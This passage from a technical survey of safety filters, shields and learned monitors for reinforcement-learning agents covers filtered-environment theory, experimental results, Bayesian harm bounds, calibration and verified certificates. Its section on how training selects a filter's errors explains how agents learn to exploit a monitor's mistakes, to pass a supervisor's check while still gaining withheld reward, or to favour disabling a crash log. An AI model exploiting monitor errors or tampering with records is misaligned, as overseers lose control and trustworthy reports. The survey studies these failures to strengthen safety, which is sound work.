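The two maxima are equal because the agent can obtain any safe action $b$ by proposing it, and the safety layer lets no unsafe action through. The right-hand side is the equation for the best safe policy in the real environment. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best value with the safety layer in place equals the value of the best safe policy in the real environment.

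When the car is 10 m from a wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, with half a second between decisions, its safe accelerations run from $-1$ to 0. Whatever the policy proposes, the car carries out an acceleration in that range, and the policy can get any acceleration in the range by proposing it.

If the designer can only compute a smaller safe set, the same reasoning shows that the agent can approach the best policy that stays inside that set. In the limit, the only reward lost is what the agent gives up by staying in the smaller set. But the theorem doesn't show how fast training converges, and most training with deep neural networks has no convergence proof to carry over.

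### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated benchmark tasks. In one task, a small car drove to a goal without touching pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it circled as fast as it could inside a square wall. The car's observations contained 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks to provide a fallback controller and an approximate safety value function.

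Two filters used these networks. The learned filter relied on the value network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The simulation-based filter ran the fallback controller in simulation for up to 100 steps after each proposed action, with a safe stop as the resting set.

Over five training runs per task, the agent with the simulation-based filter had no safety violations. The agent with the learned filter had some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered agents. One used soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm as the filtered agents, and the other used a method that limits average cost.

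In the goal task, the filtered agents earned about as much as the unfiltered SAC agent. In the circling task, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned faster than the others and ended with the highest return. The researchers suggest that driving fast in a circle tends to send the car towards the wall, so the filter kept the agent from collecting a lot of useless experience.

These results fit the theorem, although neither filter was perfect as the theorem defines it. The researchers chose the learned filter's threshold by comparing returns and violations at several values, which may make that filter look better than it would on a new task.

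### Removing the layer after training

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 settings. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that decreased as it approached its target. The researchers tested the trained agents with the safety layer on and off.

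The table shows how often the spacecraft docked successfully. These agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and a safety layer that intervened by switching to a fallback controller. "Punished" means that the agent lost a little reward whenever the layer intervened.

| Task | How the layer checks safety | Punished | Success with layer | Success without |
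|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Simulates the fallback | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Simulates the fallback | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | Simulates the fallback | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Simulates the fallback | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 2D docking | Formula for the safe set | No | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2D docking | Formula for the safe set | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 |

In two dimensions, many agents trained with a simulating layer could not dock without it. Punishment reduced this dependence but did not remove it. In three dimensions, the punished agents did as well without the layer as with it.

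The success rates understate how much some agents relied on the layer. The unpunished agents trained with a formula-based layer still docked 83% of the time without it, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average flight. The punished agents flew more slowly and broke a limit about once every 700 steps. Agents trained with identical settings but different random seeds also varied in how much they depended on the layer, so ten agents per setting give only a rough idea of how common dependence is.

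The theorem assumes that the filter stays on after training, so none of this contradicts it. Suppose the car has a correcting layer and is rewarded for reaching the wall as quickly as possible. A policy that always proposes full acceleration is then optimal, so training with the layer on would not teach the policy to brake. From the 10 m state, the layer makes the car coast for half a second and then brake until it stops at the wall, which is the fastest safe approach. Without the layer, the same policy drives the car into the wall at 6 m/s after two seconds.

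An agent's dependence on the safety layer is therefore acceptable if the layer is sure to remain in place. For agents that must eventually work without one, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training with no layer and penalising violations of the safety rule. This method requires a setting where violations during training do no harm, such as a simulator.

### Which action to record

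When the layer changes an action, the training program must credit the result to either the proposed action or the one carried out. If the policy proposes $+1$ and the layer makes the car coast, the program can record the outcome as the result of $+1$ or of $0$.

Recording the proposed action matches the theorem, because the agent then learns what each proposal leads to in the filtered environment. It can propose $+1$ repeatedly without danger. Recording the executed action gives the agent accurate information about the real car but no evidence about $+1$, because the layer never lets that action through. The blocked action remains unsupported, and if the agent overestimates its value, no data corrects the estimate.

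Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning updated on the executed actions learns the best policy for the environment without the layer, provided that the agent keeps executing every action in every state. A layer that always blocks some actions breaks that condition, but the result still shows that the algorithm tends towards a policy that chooses actions as though nothing will change them.

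Correcting such a policy's proposals afterwards can reduce reward, as with post-shielding. If a building blocks a drone's way, the smallest correction might be to turn 20 degrees right, into a long detour, even though turning 30 degrees left would lead to a short one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) recommends that a Q-learning agent instead choose the safe action with the highest estimated value, which here means turning left.

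Policy-gradient methods such as PPO have less choice about which action to record, because replacing the policy's action with the safety layer's distorts the gradient calculation. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) say that these methods must record the policy's action, while methods that can learn from another controller's behaviour, such as SAC, may record either.

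When Hamilton and colleagues recorded the executed action with PPO, none of the agents docked in the two-dimensional task with the formula-based layer. On the pendulum, PPO's average return was 851 with the layer and 307 without it, compared with about 988 when they recorded the proposed action. SAC agents learned the pendulum task well with either kind of recording.

### Proposals that all have the same effect

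At the 10 m state, a correcting layer turns every proposal between 0 and $+1$ into 0. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It is a problem for methods that improve a policy by calculating how a small change in the proposal would change the estimated value. Suppose the best acceleration is $-0.5$ and the policy proposes $+0.5$. A proposal of $+0.4$ or $+0.6$ would have the same result, so the calculation doesn't move the policy towards braking.

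Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training a policy with a safety layer in place. Training can treat the layer as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or as the last step of the policy, so that gradients are calculated through the layer. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases, but training can go differently.

If the safety layer is part of the policy, the calculation always loses the part of the signal that would move a blocked proposal directly back towards the safe actions. If the layer is part of the environment, that signal disappears completely only when the value network is perfect. An imperfect network may smooth over the region where the true value is flat, and so still move the policy towards the safe actions.

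In tests with a refined version of DDPG, treating the safety layer as part of the environment did clearly better than treating it as part of the policy at controlling a drone, managing a building's energy use and navigating around obstacles. The two approaches did about equally well at balancing a pendulum. Several training runs with the layer inside the policy never converged. For some policy-gradient methods that estimate the values of states instead of actions, the two approaches produce identical updates.

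### Penalties for intervention

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r_{\text{train}} = r - w\,\|a - \phi(s,a)\|^2.$$

With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.25 for proposing $+0.5$ at the 10 m state and 0.16 for proposing $+0.4$, so training now pushes the policy towards the safe range. A fixed penalty for each intervention would be the same for both proposals.

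With a perfect filter, the penalty does not reduce the best achievable reward. If a policy relies on corrections, another policy could propose the corrected actions directly, with the same results and no penalty. The best policy under the penalty therefore never needs a correction in the states it visits. In practice, training may not find that policy, and an agent that explores at random may avoid penalties by staying farther from the boundary than it needs to.

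In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, agents with the safety layer inside the policy did at least as well as agents with it in the environment, given suitable penalties, but they took 3 to 12 times as much computing time to train. Penalties helped less in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles. Agents that used a policy-gradient method did slightly worse on that task with every remedy the researchers tried.

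Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty's weight on a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly outside the permitted area, so following it exactly would break a constraint. They trained some agents with a predictive safety filter and others without one. The highest possible return was 250. A higher roughness figure means the rotor commands changed more abruptly when the filter was on.

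| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, $w=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, $w=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, $w=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, $w=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

With a small weight, the policy depended almost completely on the filter. With a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return, but the agents then broke the constraints, so a stable return without the filter does not show that a policy is safe without it.

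Agents trained with the filter also had to start each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan, which corresponds to the theorem's assumption about starting states. They violated constraints on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for agents that had no filter or penalty. Some violations remained because the researchers had relaxed the filter's constraints so that it could always find a solution. With $w=1$, each training step took about five times as long, but the agents needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200.

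Training with the filter had only a small advantage over training with a penalty for violations. On a real drone, where the highest possible return was 375, agents trained with the filter and a weight of 1 scored 316. Agents trained without the filter but with the penalty scored 312, and agents trained with neither scored 264. The main benefit of keeping the filter on during training is probably fewer violations, which matters most when training takes place on real hardware.

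### Preventing repeated blocked proposals

A policy that keeps proposing blocked actions can cause chattering. Aliasing helps explain why training may not stop this. If the reward depends only on speed, a jerky approach to the wall can score as well as a smooth one.

Penalising corrections reduced chattering in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulations, as the roughness figures show. They also reduced it by having the deployed filter consider the policy's next two proposals instead of just one. A designer can also reward smoothness directly, provided the state includes the previous command so that the agent can tell when it is about to change commands abruptly.

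In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tell the agent whether the safety layer intervened on the previous step and subtract 100 from its reward for each intervention. Their agents choose both an action and how long to wait before the next control update, and they earn a bonus for waiting longer. When the bonus was large, some agents waited too long and triggered the layer repeatedly. SAC agents learned to avoid interventions entirely on all three of the simpler machines, but PPO agents on the pendulum either triggered the layer repeatedly or converged on the shortest wait.

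Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more than SAC from training with a safety layer. Haroon and colleagues suggest that rare, large penalties are easier to learn from when an algorithm can reuse old experience, as SAC does. The best algorithm may therefore depend on the size and frequency of the penalties, so neither result supports a general rule.

### How training can select a filter's errors

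So far the layer has mostly judged actions correctly. If its monitor sometimes accepts an unsafe action, there is a reason to expect training to find those mistakes:

1. The monitor accepts some unsafe actions.
2. In some situations, one of these actions earns more reward than any safe action, even after subtracting what a failure would cost the agent.
3. The agent tries such actions often enough to learn what they earn.
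4. The training method credits each proposal with what happens after the layer has processed it.
5. Training therefore makes these actions more common, and the layer fails more often with the trained policy than with an untrained one.

The proof of the filtered-environment theorem supports this conclusion, because the equality between the two maxima does not depend on the accepted actions being safe. If the layer also accepts some unsafe actions, the agent approaches the best policy that uses only accepted actions.

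Suppose a drone can choose among 1,000 routes, and the monitor wrongly accepts one dangerous shortcut that is also the fastest. A policy that picks routes at random takes the shortcut on 0.1% of flights, while one that maximises reward takes it on every flight. Testing the monitor on random routes would therefore underestimate the reward-maximising policy's failure rate by a factor of up to 1,000. This problem can arise even when all of the agent's value estimates are correct, unlike the overestimation that makes untried actions attractive.

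Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned action filter. They also simulated a supervisor who checks a policy before letting it act. One of their algorithms, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward, found one that passed the check and still earned the reward the supervisor was trying to withhold. The simulation had only three states, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would in a realistic task.

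The argument fails if any of its premises is false. A monitor that errs only by rejecting safe actions reduces the agent's reward but still blocks every unsafe action. An agent that never tries an unsafe action the monitor wrongly accepts cannot learn that the action is rewarded, though more training gives it more chances to try one.

The second premise is false when a failure reduces the agent's reward enough, just as a large enough crash penalty gives the drone a reason to avoid the alley. In the Safety Gymnasium tests, a violation ended the episode, so the agent lost all later reward. The unfiltered SAC agent had fewer violations as it learned, and the same loss should discourage a filtered agent from using the filter's mistakes. Like a penalty, losing later reward is less effective against rare failures.

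The fourth premise is false for Q-learning that records executed actions. In Langlois and Everitt's simulation, the agent kept proposing actions the supervisor had forbidden, and the supervisor kept catching them. They consider this arguably preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious. But if the supervisor wrongly accepts an action that the agent rates highly, the agent may still take it.

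An agent that ignores every change to its actions, including those made by the safety layer, also ignores damage to its own ability to act. In a second set of tests, the algorithms that did not learn to prevent interruptions failed to avoid a bottle of whisky that made many of their later moves random.

Penalising interventions does not remove the problem, because it trains the policy to propose whatever the monitor accepts, including unsafe actions it accepts by mistake. Developers of language models face a similar difficulty when they train a model against a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.

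A proof that covers every possible proposal still holds after the policy is retrained, but a measured error rate may not. Engineers who have only measured the monitor's errors need to measure them again on the trained policy's own proposals. Fixing those errors changes the filtered environment, so they may have to retrain the policy and test the monitor again.

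## Monitors that are uncertain about the world

Even a probabilistic shield needs transition probabilities that the designer knows or can estimate for every action. For many tasks, nobody has a model that good. In that case, a monitor can judge an action by its risk under each of several possible models, or it can learn from data to recognise danger. These guarantees are weaker than a shield's. Some hold only with a certain probability, some only in situations like those used to calibrate the monitor, and some only for a learned model of the machine.

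### Theories, evidence and harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a monitor that is uncertain about which model of the world is correct. Each candidate model, called a theory, assigns a probability to every possible observation and to the event that an action causes harm. Harm, written $H$, is a binary event that could be defined, for example, as reaching a failure state.

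The monitor gives each theory $\tau$ a prior weight $P(\tau)$ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. For a dataset $D$ of independent observations $z$, the updated weight, called the posterior, is

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z).$$

Suppose a drone is considering flying under a bridge for the first time, and its monitor has three theories about what is there.

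| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Turbulence | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Hanging cable | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior, is

$$0.70 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \approx 3.6\%.$$

A monitor that applied a 5% limit to this average would allow the flight, but if there is a cable, the true risk is 60%. The average is a good guide if the drone meets many such bridges and about 5% of them have cables. Bengio and colleagues instead look for an upper bound on the risk under the true theory, whichever one that is.

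### A bound for independent data

For the first bound, the monitor multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the risk that theory predicts, and picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest product. Here the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.03, so the monitor picks the cable theory and uses its predicted risk of 60%.

The bound has four assumptions. The observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. The theories can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite. The true theory $\tau^*$ is on the list with a prior weight above zero. No two theories predict the same distribution of observations. Under these assumptions, the true theory eventually gets the largest posterior weight and keeps it. From then on,

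$$P(\tau^*|D)\,P_{\tilde\tau}(H) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau|D)\,P_{\tilde\tau}(H) \;\ge\; P(\tau^*|D)\,P_{\tau^*}(H).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior probability than $\tau^*$, and the right-hand one holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the highest product of posterior probability and risk. Dividing by $P(\tau^*|D)$ shows that the risk under the chosen theory is at least the true risk.

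The proof does not show how much data this takes. Suppose there really is a cable, but misleading early evidence has reduced the cable theory's weight to 0.5%. The monitor would then pick the turbulence theory and treat the risk as 2%.

The last assumption is a problem for unsupported actions. If the theories differ only about the space under the bridge, a drone that never flies there will observe the same things whichever theory is true, so its data cannot change their relative weights. One harmless flight under the bridge would cut the cable theory's weight from 5% to about 2%, but the monitor has to judge that flight before it happens.

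### The plausibility cut-off

Independence fails for any agent that learns as it acts, because its choices depend on what it has already observed. The second bound allows dependent data, and it also allows theories that make identical predictions. It relies on a limit to how far the true theory's weight can fall. When the true theory generates the observations, the inverse of its weight never rises on average:

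$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{P(\tau^* \mid D, z)}\right] \le \frac{1}{P(\tau^* \mid D)}.$$

A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a one-in-$k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. For example, if its prior weight was one third, the chance that its weight ever falls below one thirtieth is at most 10%.

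This bounds the true risk by the highest product of weight and predicted risk, divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. If each theory about the bridge started with a weight of one third and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound is $0.03/0.033$, or 90%. If the true theory started with a weight of only 1%, the bound would be 3,000%, which is useless.

Bengio and colleagues tighten the bound by discarding implausible theories. The monitor ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. The turbulence theory stays if $\alpha$ is at most $0.25/0.95$, or about 0.26, and the cable theory stays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05.

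| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Highest risk | Risk limit of 5% | Risk limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | All three | 60% | Blocked | Blocked |
| 0.05 to 0.26 | Calm air, turbulence | 2% | Allowed | Blocked |
| Above 0.26 | Calm air | 0.1% | Allowed | Allowed |

With the same evidence and risk limit, the choice of the cut-off $\alpha$ can determine whether the drone flies. By the theorem, if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P(\tau^*)$, the remaining theories include the true one at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. With prior weights of one third, a cut-off of 0.03 limits the chance of ever discarding the true theory to about 9%. Raising the cut-off to 0.06 allows the flight under a 5% risk limit, but the chance of discarding the true theory could then be as high as 18%.

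### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these monitors on a simulated bandit, a gambling machine with ten arms that pay random rewards. Each arm had ten features that were either present or absent. The agent could see the features but did not know which of them paid. Each of the 1,024 possible sets of paying features was a theory with equal prior weight. Every pull paid one unit for each paying feature the arm had, plus random noise. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold near the average reward expected from the best arm, so high rewards were also dangerous.

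Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes. They compared their two bounds with a monitor that used the average risk and one that knew the true theory.

- The monitor that knew the true theory prevented nearly all explosions when the risk limit was low. With a limit of 10% per pull, explosions were common. If every pull carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion in 25 pulls would be 93%.
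- The average-risk monitor prevented every explosion at low limits but allowed many at higher ones. It generally earned less than the monitor that knew the true theory.
- The bound with a cut-off blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was close to 0 and very little when $\alpha$ was close to 1. In between, it performed much like the average-risk monitor, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.
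- The bound for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as strict as the other bound with a low $\alpha$.

The cautious bound therefore had no clear advantage over a simple average. Its guarantee was also hard to use, because with a prior weight of 1 in 1,024 on the truth, a 90% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.0001.

In a separate test with an agent that pulled arms at random, high values of $\alpha$ gave an estimate above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. However, the estimate was usually too low for arms whose true risk was 50%, and most of the overestimates came from less dangerous arms. This matters because a reward-maximising agent would favour the dangerous arms.

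### Objections to the Bayesian monitor

The guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior weight, and a real designer may not have thought of that theory. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin where the only theories with any prior weight are that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior then swings between the two forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. They note that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on whichever theories are closest to the truth. They also hope for bounds that need only partial theories, much as a person can imagine what could go wrong without modelling the whole world. Neither point restores the guarantee, because the closest available theory may still underestimate the risk.

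The posterior is also too hard to compute exactly for a realistic set of theories, and finding all the theories above the cut-off is harder still. The proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior. But the network can be wrong, and the researchers ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, respond to part of this problem. They would train the predictor without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The monitor would add a margin for approximation error and withhold approval when it was too uncertain. They prove that

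$$\Pr[\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}] \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the bound would be 0.1%. They argue that both numbers should be small, because causing a serious disaster would take many coordinated underestimates of harm, but they have not measured either. The argument also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures safety against the posterior instead of the real world, so it does not cover a cable that the data gave no reason to expect.

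A third objection is that the monitor may block nearly everything, as it did in the bandit experiment when the cut-off was low. This can happen because some theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as in the work on pessimistic agents, but they list overcaution as an open problem.

The record of harm can also be wrong. Suppose a drone logs its own crashes. One theory predicts when crashes happen, and another predicts when the log records a crash. As long as the log works, the two make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change. If the log fails, the evidence favours the theory about the log, and disabling the log then appears to prevent harm. A low enough cut-off will very probably keep both theories until the first failure. If the theory about real crashes also counts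 tampering with the log as harm, the monitor can block the first attempt. But a low cut-off again makes the monitor block more harmless actions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Most learned monitors do not keep a list of theories. For a robot with a camera, designers often train a neural network, called a world model, to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict how an action will change that state. A latent safety filter learns an approximate Hamilton–Jacobi value function from the futures that the world model predicts.

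Those predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model for a simulated car, trained on data in which the car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a path into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would classify the path as safe.

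To fix this, they train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions differ. The filter treats any prediction with too much disagreement as a failure state. It then works backwards from these states and the known failures, so it steers the robot away before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation. They tested the method on a robot arm in tasks that included the block-stacking game Jenga, where the training data lacked most of the ways a tower can fall.

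Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car collided with an obstacle under each of the earlier filters tested, including the one based on disagreement. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. When recent errors are large, it uses the lowest safety value within a larger distance of the predicted state. With this filter, the car turned away in time. The method can only react to errors it has already observed, so it needs to observe some error before a dangerous one occurs.

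No detector can work perfectly when the same input can come from both familiar and unfamiliar situations. If a cable is too thin for the drone's camera to detect, the image is the same with and without it. Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility results of this kind, along with conditions under which learning a detector is possible. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) similarly notes that a filter can only distinguish situations that the latent state keeps separate. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter has to accept both or reject both.

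### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a common way to choose the threshold above which a detector raises an alarm. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful robot runs for each task, records the highest alarm score in each run, and sets the threshold at the maximum of the 19. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks first, and so causes a false alarm, is one in twenty.

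This works for any score, however poor. A detector that gave every run a random score would also raise false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but it would detect only 5% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that calibration on successful runs limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set of 19 runs may be higher.

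The ranking argument requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings as reasons they may not. Retraining the policy also breaks this assumption. To compensate, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) raises the threshold in proportion to the size of each policy change. This requires a known limit on how strongly other people or vehicles react to the change. Even adjusting the safety layer can require a new calibration, as *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) points out for adaptive cruise control.

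Adaptive versions change the threshold during operation and guarantee a long-run error rate instead. The basic method does not need new data to resemble old data. Cao and Bansal also cap their filter's allowance for prediction errors at a value calibrated on earlier runs, so their theorem does assume that a new run resembles those. Under that assumption, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the allowance is, with high probability, at most

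$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ are error rates that the designer chooses, $T$ is the number of steps and $\lambda$ sets how fast the filter adapts. With values of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 for $\alpha$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\lambda$, the bound is 34% for a run of 100 steps and about 17% for 1,000. It limits how often the allowance is too small but not when. All the errors could occur as the car approaches a wall.

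A learned monitor may also output a probability of collision. Its predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the actions given a 10% risk lead to collisions. Calibration is not enough for safety, because a monitor that gave every action the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a safe action from a dangerous one. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses calibrated predictions only to rank actions, and a separate model-based shield decides which are allowed. In simulation, the share of collisions that the predictor missed fell from 21% to 14%, which would still be far too high if the predictor were the only protection.

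Engineers can also test the whole system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the policy with its filter from randomly chosen starting states and counts the failures. If 1,000 runs produce none, its formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of runs from the same distribution will be safe. This bounds the failure rate, which a threshold calibrated on successful runs does not do, but the bound applies only to the policy and filter that were tested.

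### Neural safety certificates

A neural safety certificate is a network $V$ whose non-negative values are meant to mark a safe set. For a fallback controller $\pi_{\text{fb}}$ and a machine whose next state is $f(s,a)$, it must satisfy two conditions in every state:

$$V(s) \ge 0 \Rightarrow s \notin \mathcal{F}, \qquad V(s)\ge 0 \Rightarrow V\big(f(s,\pi_{\text{fb}}(s))\big) \ge 0.$$

Training a network to meet these conditions on sampled states does not prove that it meets them everywhere. The value network in Oh and colleagues' learned filter had no such proof, and agents using the filter still had some violations. Verification uses a solver to search the whole state space for a counterexample.

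In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a certificate on regions where it fails and then verify the result. The table compares their certificates with an earlier method by how much they cover of the region from which the fallback controller is actually safe. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| System | State variables | Earlier method | New method |
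|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Small racing car | 4 | None within 150 minutes | 61.6% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% |

The certificates are small, with two layers of 32 units each. More importantly, the solver checks them against a neural network that imitates the machine under its fallback controller. The safety proof for the real machine assumes that this learned copy is exact throughout the certified region. Clement and colleagues say that a safety margin could account for the copy's errors, but they did not include one in the verification.

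The certificate then served as a safety filter for the racing car. In five simulated runs with obstacles, sensor errors and a steering delay, the car had no collisions. Without the filter, it collided in all five. The fallback controller alone collided in four, although it was proved to keep the car safe from any certified state. One likely reason is that the verified model has a corridor of constant width, while obstacles narrow the real corridor. The filter also did well on a physical track with six obstacles. But five simulated runs without a collision are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 45%.

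*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training with verification. The training loss covers whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of zero is a proof of safety. The proof applies to the equations of motion used in the calculation, and engineers still have to show that those equations describe the real machine.

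### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general design for powerful AI systems that includes many of these methods. The design has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the Bayesian monitor, these parts are the set of theories, the harm event and the bound on its probability. In the racing car, they are the learned copy of the dynamics, the corridor limits and the solver.

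Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, criticises this approach in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that even a small language model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He also argues that relying on a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products harmless to humans. He considers such a proof far beyond present biology.

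*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the side of caution. For the car approaching a wall, engineers do not need the exact braking force, only a lower bound on it. A monitor can also watch for observations that contradict the model and switch to a fallback controller. In the comments, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the DNA proposal, says that the machines would only have to check sequences against an approved list. He agrees that proofs about the weights of large models are probably impractical. Instead, the AI system would supply a proof with each proposed action, and a simple program would check the proof before allowing the action.

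The guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring for anomalies can reveal that the model is wrong, so one critic's claim that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is unconvincing. Another commenter asks how anyone could build a cautious but useful model of human psychology, which is harder to answer. The post accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists already understand well. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much valuable work falls within those limits.

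*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds the theoretical limit that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case once cases can be arbitrarily complex. Any such verifier will therefore fail to approve some safe actions, but the approvals it does give can still be reliable.

The British research agency ARIA funds work on this design through its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple says the programme dropped a plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme instead expanded its tools for writing and checking proofs, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such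 as power grids and water systems. A firewall is an easier case than a drone because its code already provides an exact description of much of what the world model has to cover.

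## What every guarantee assumes

Engineers use the word "guarantee" for anything from a long run of successful tests to a proof that a machine will never fail. These support very different claims, but all depend on assumptions about the machine, its sensors and its surroundings. If one of those assumptions is false, a proof may still be mathematically correct, but it no longer applies to the machine.

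### Four kinds of guarantee

An absolute guarantee covers all future time. If the machine starts in the safe set $\Omega$, then whatever disturbances the model allows,

$$s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Barrier functions, predictive filters and absolute shields can all provide this guarantee, but it does not cover events that are impossible in the model, however often they happen in reality.

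A probabilistic guarantee over a horizon limits the chance of failure within $h$ steps:

$$\Pr\left[\,s_t \in \mathcal{F} \ \text{for some } t \le h\,\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

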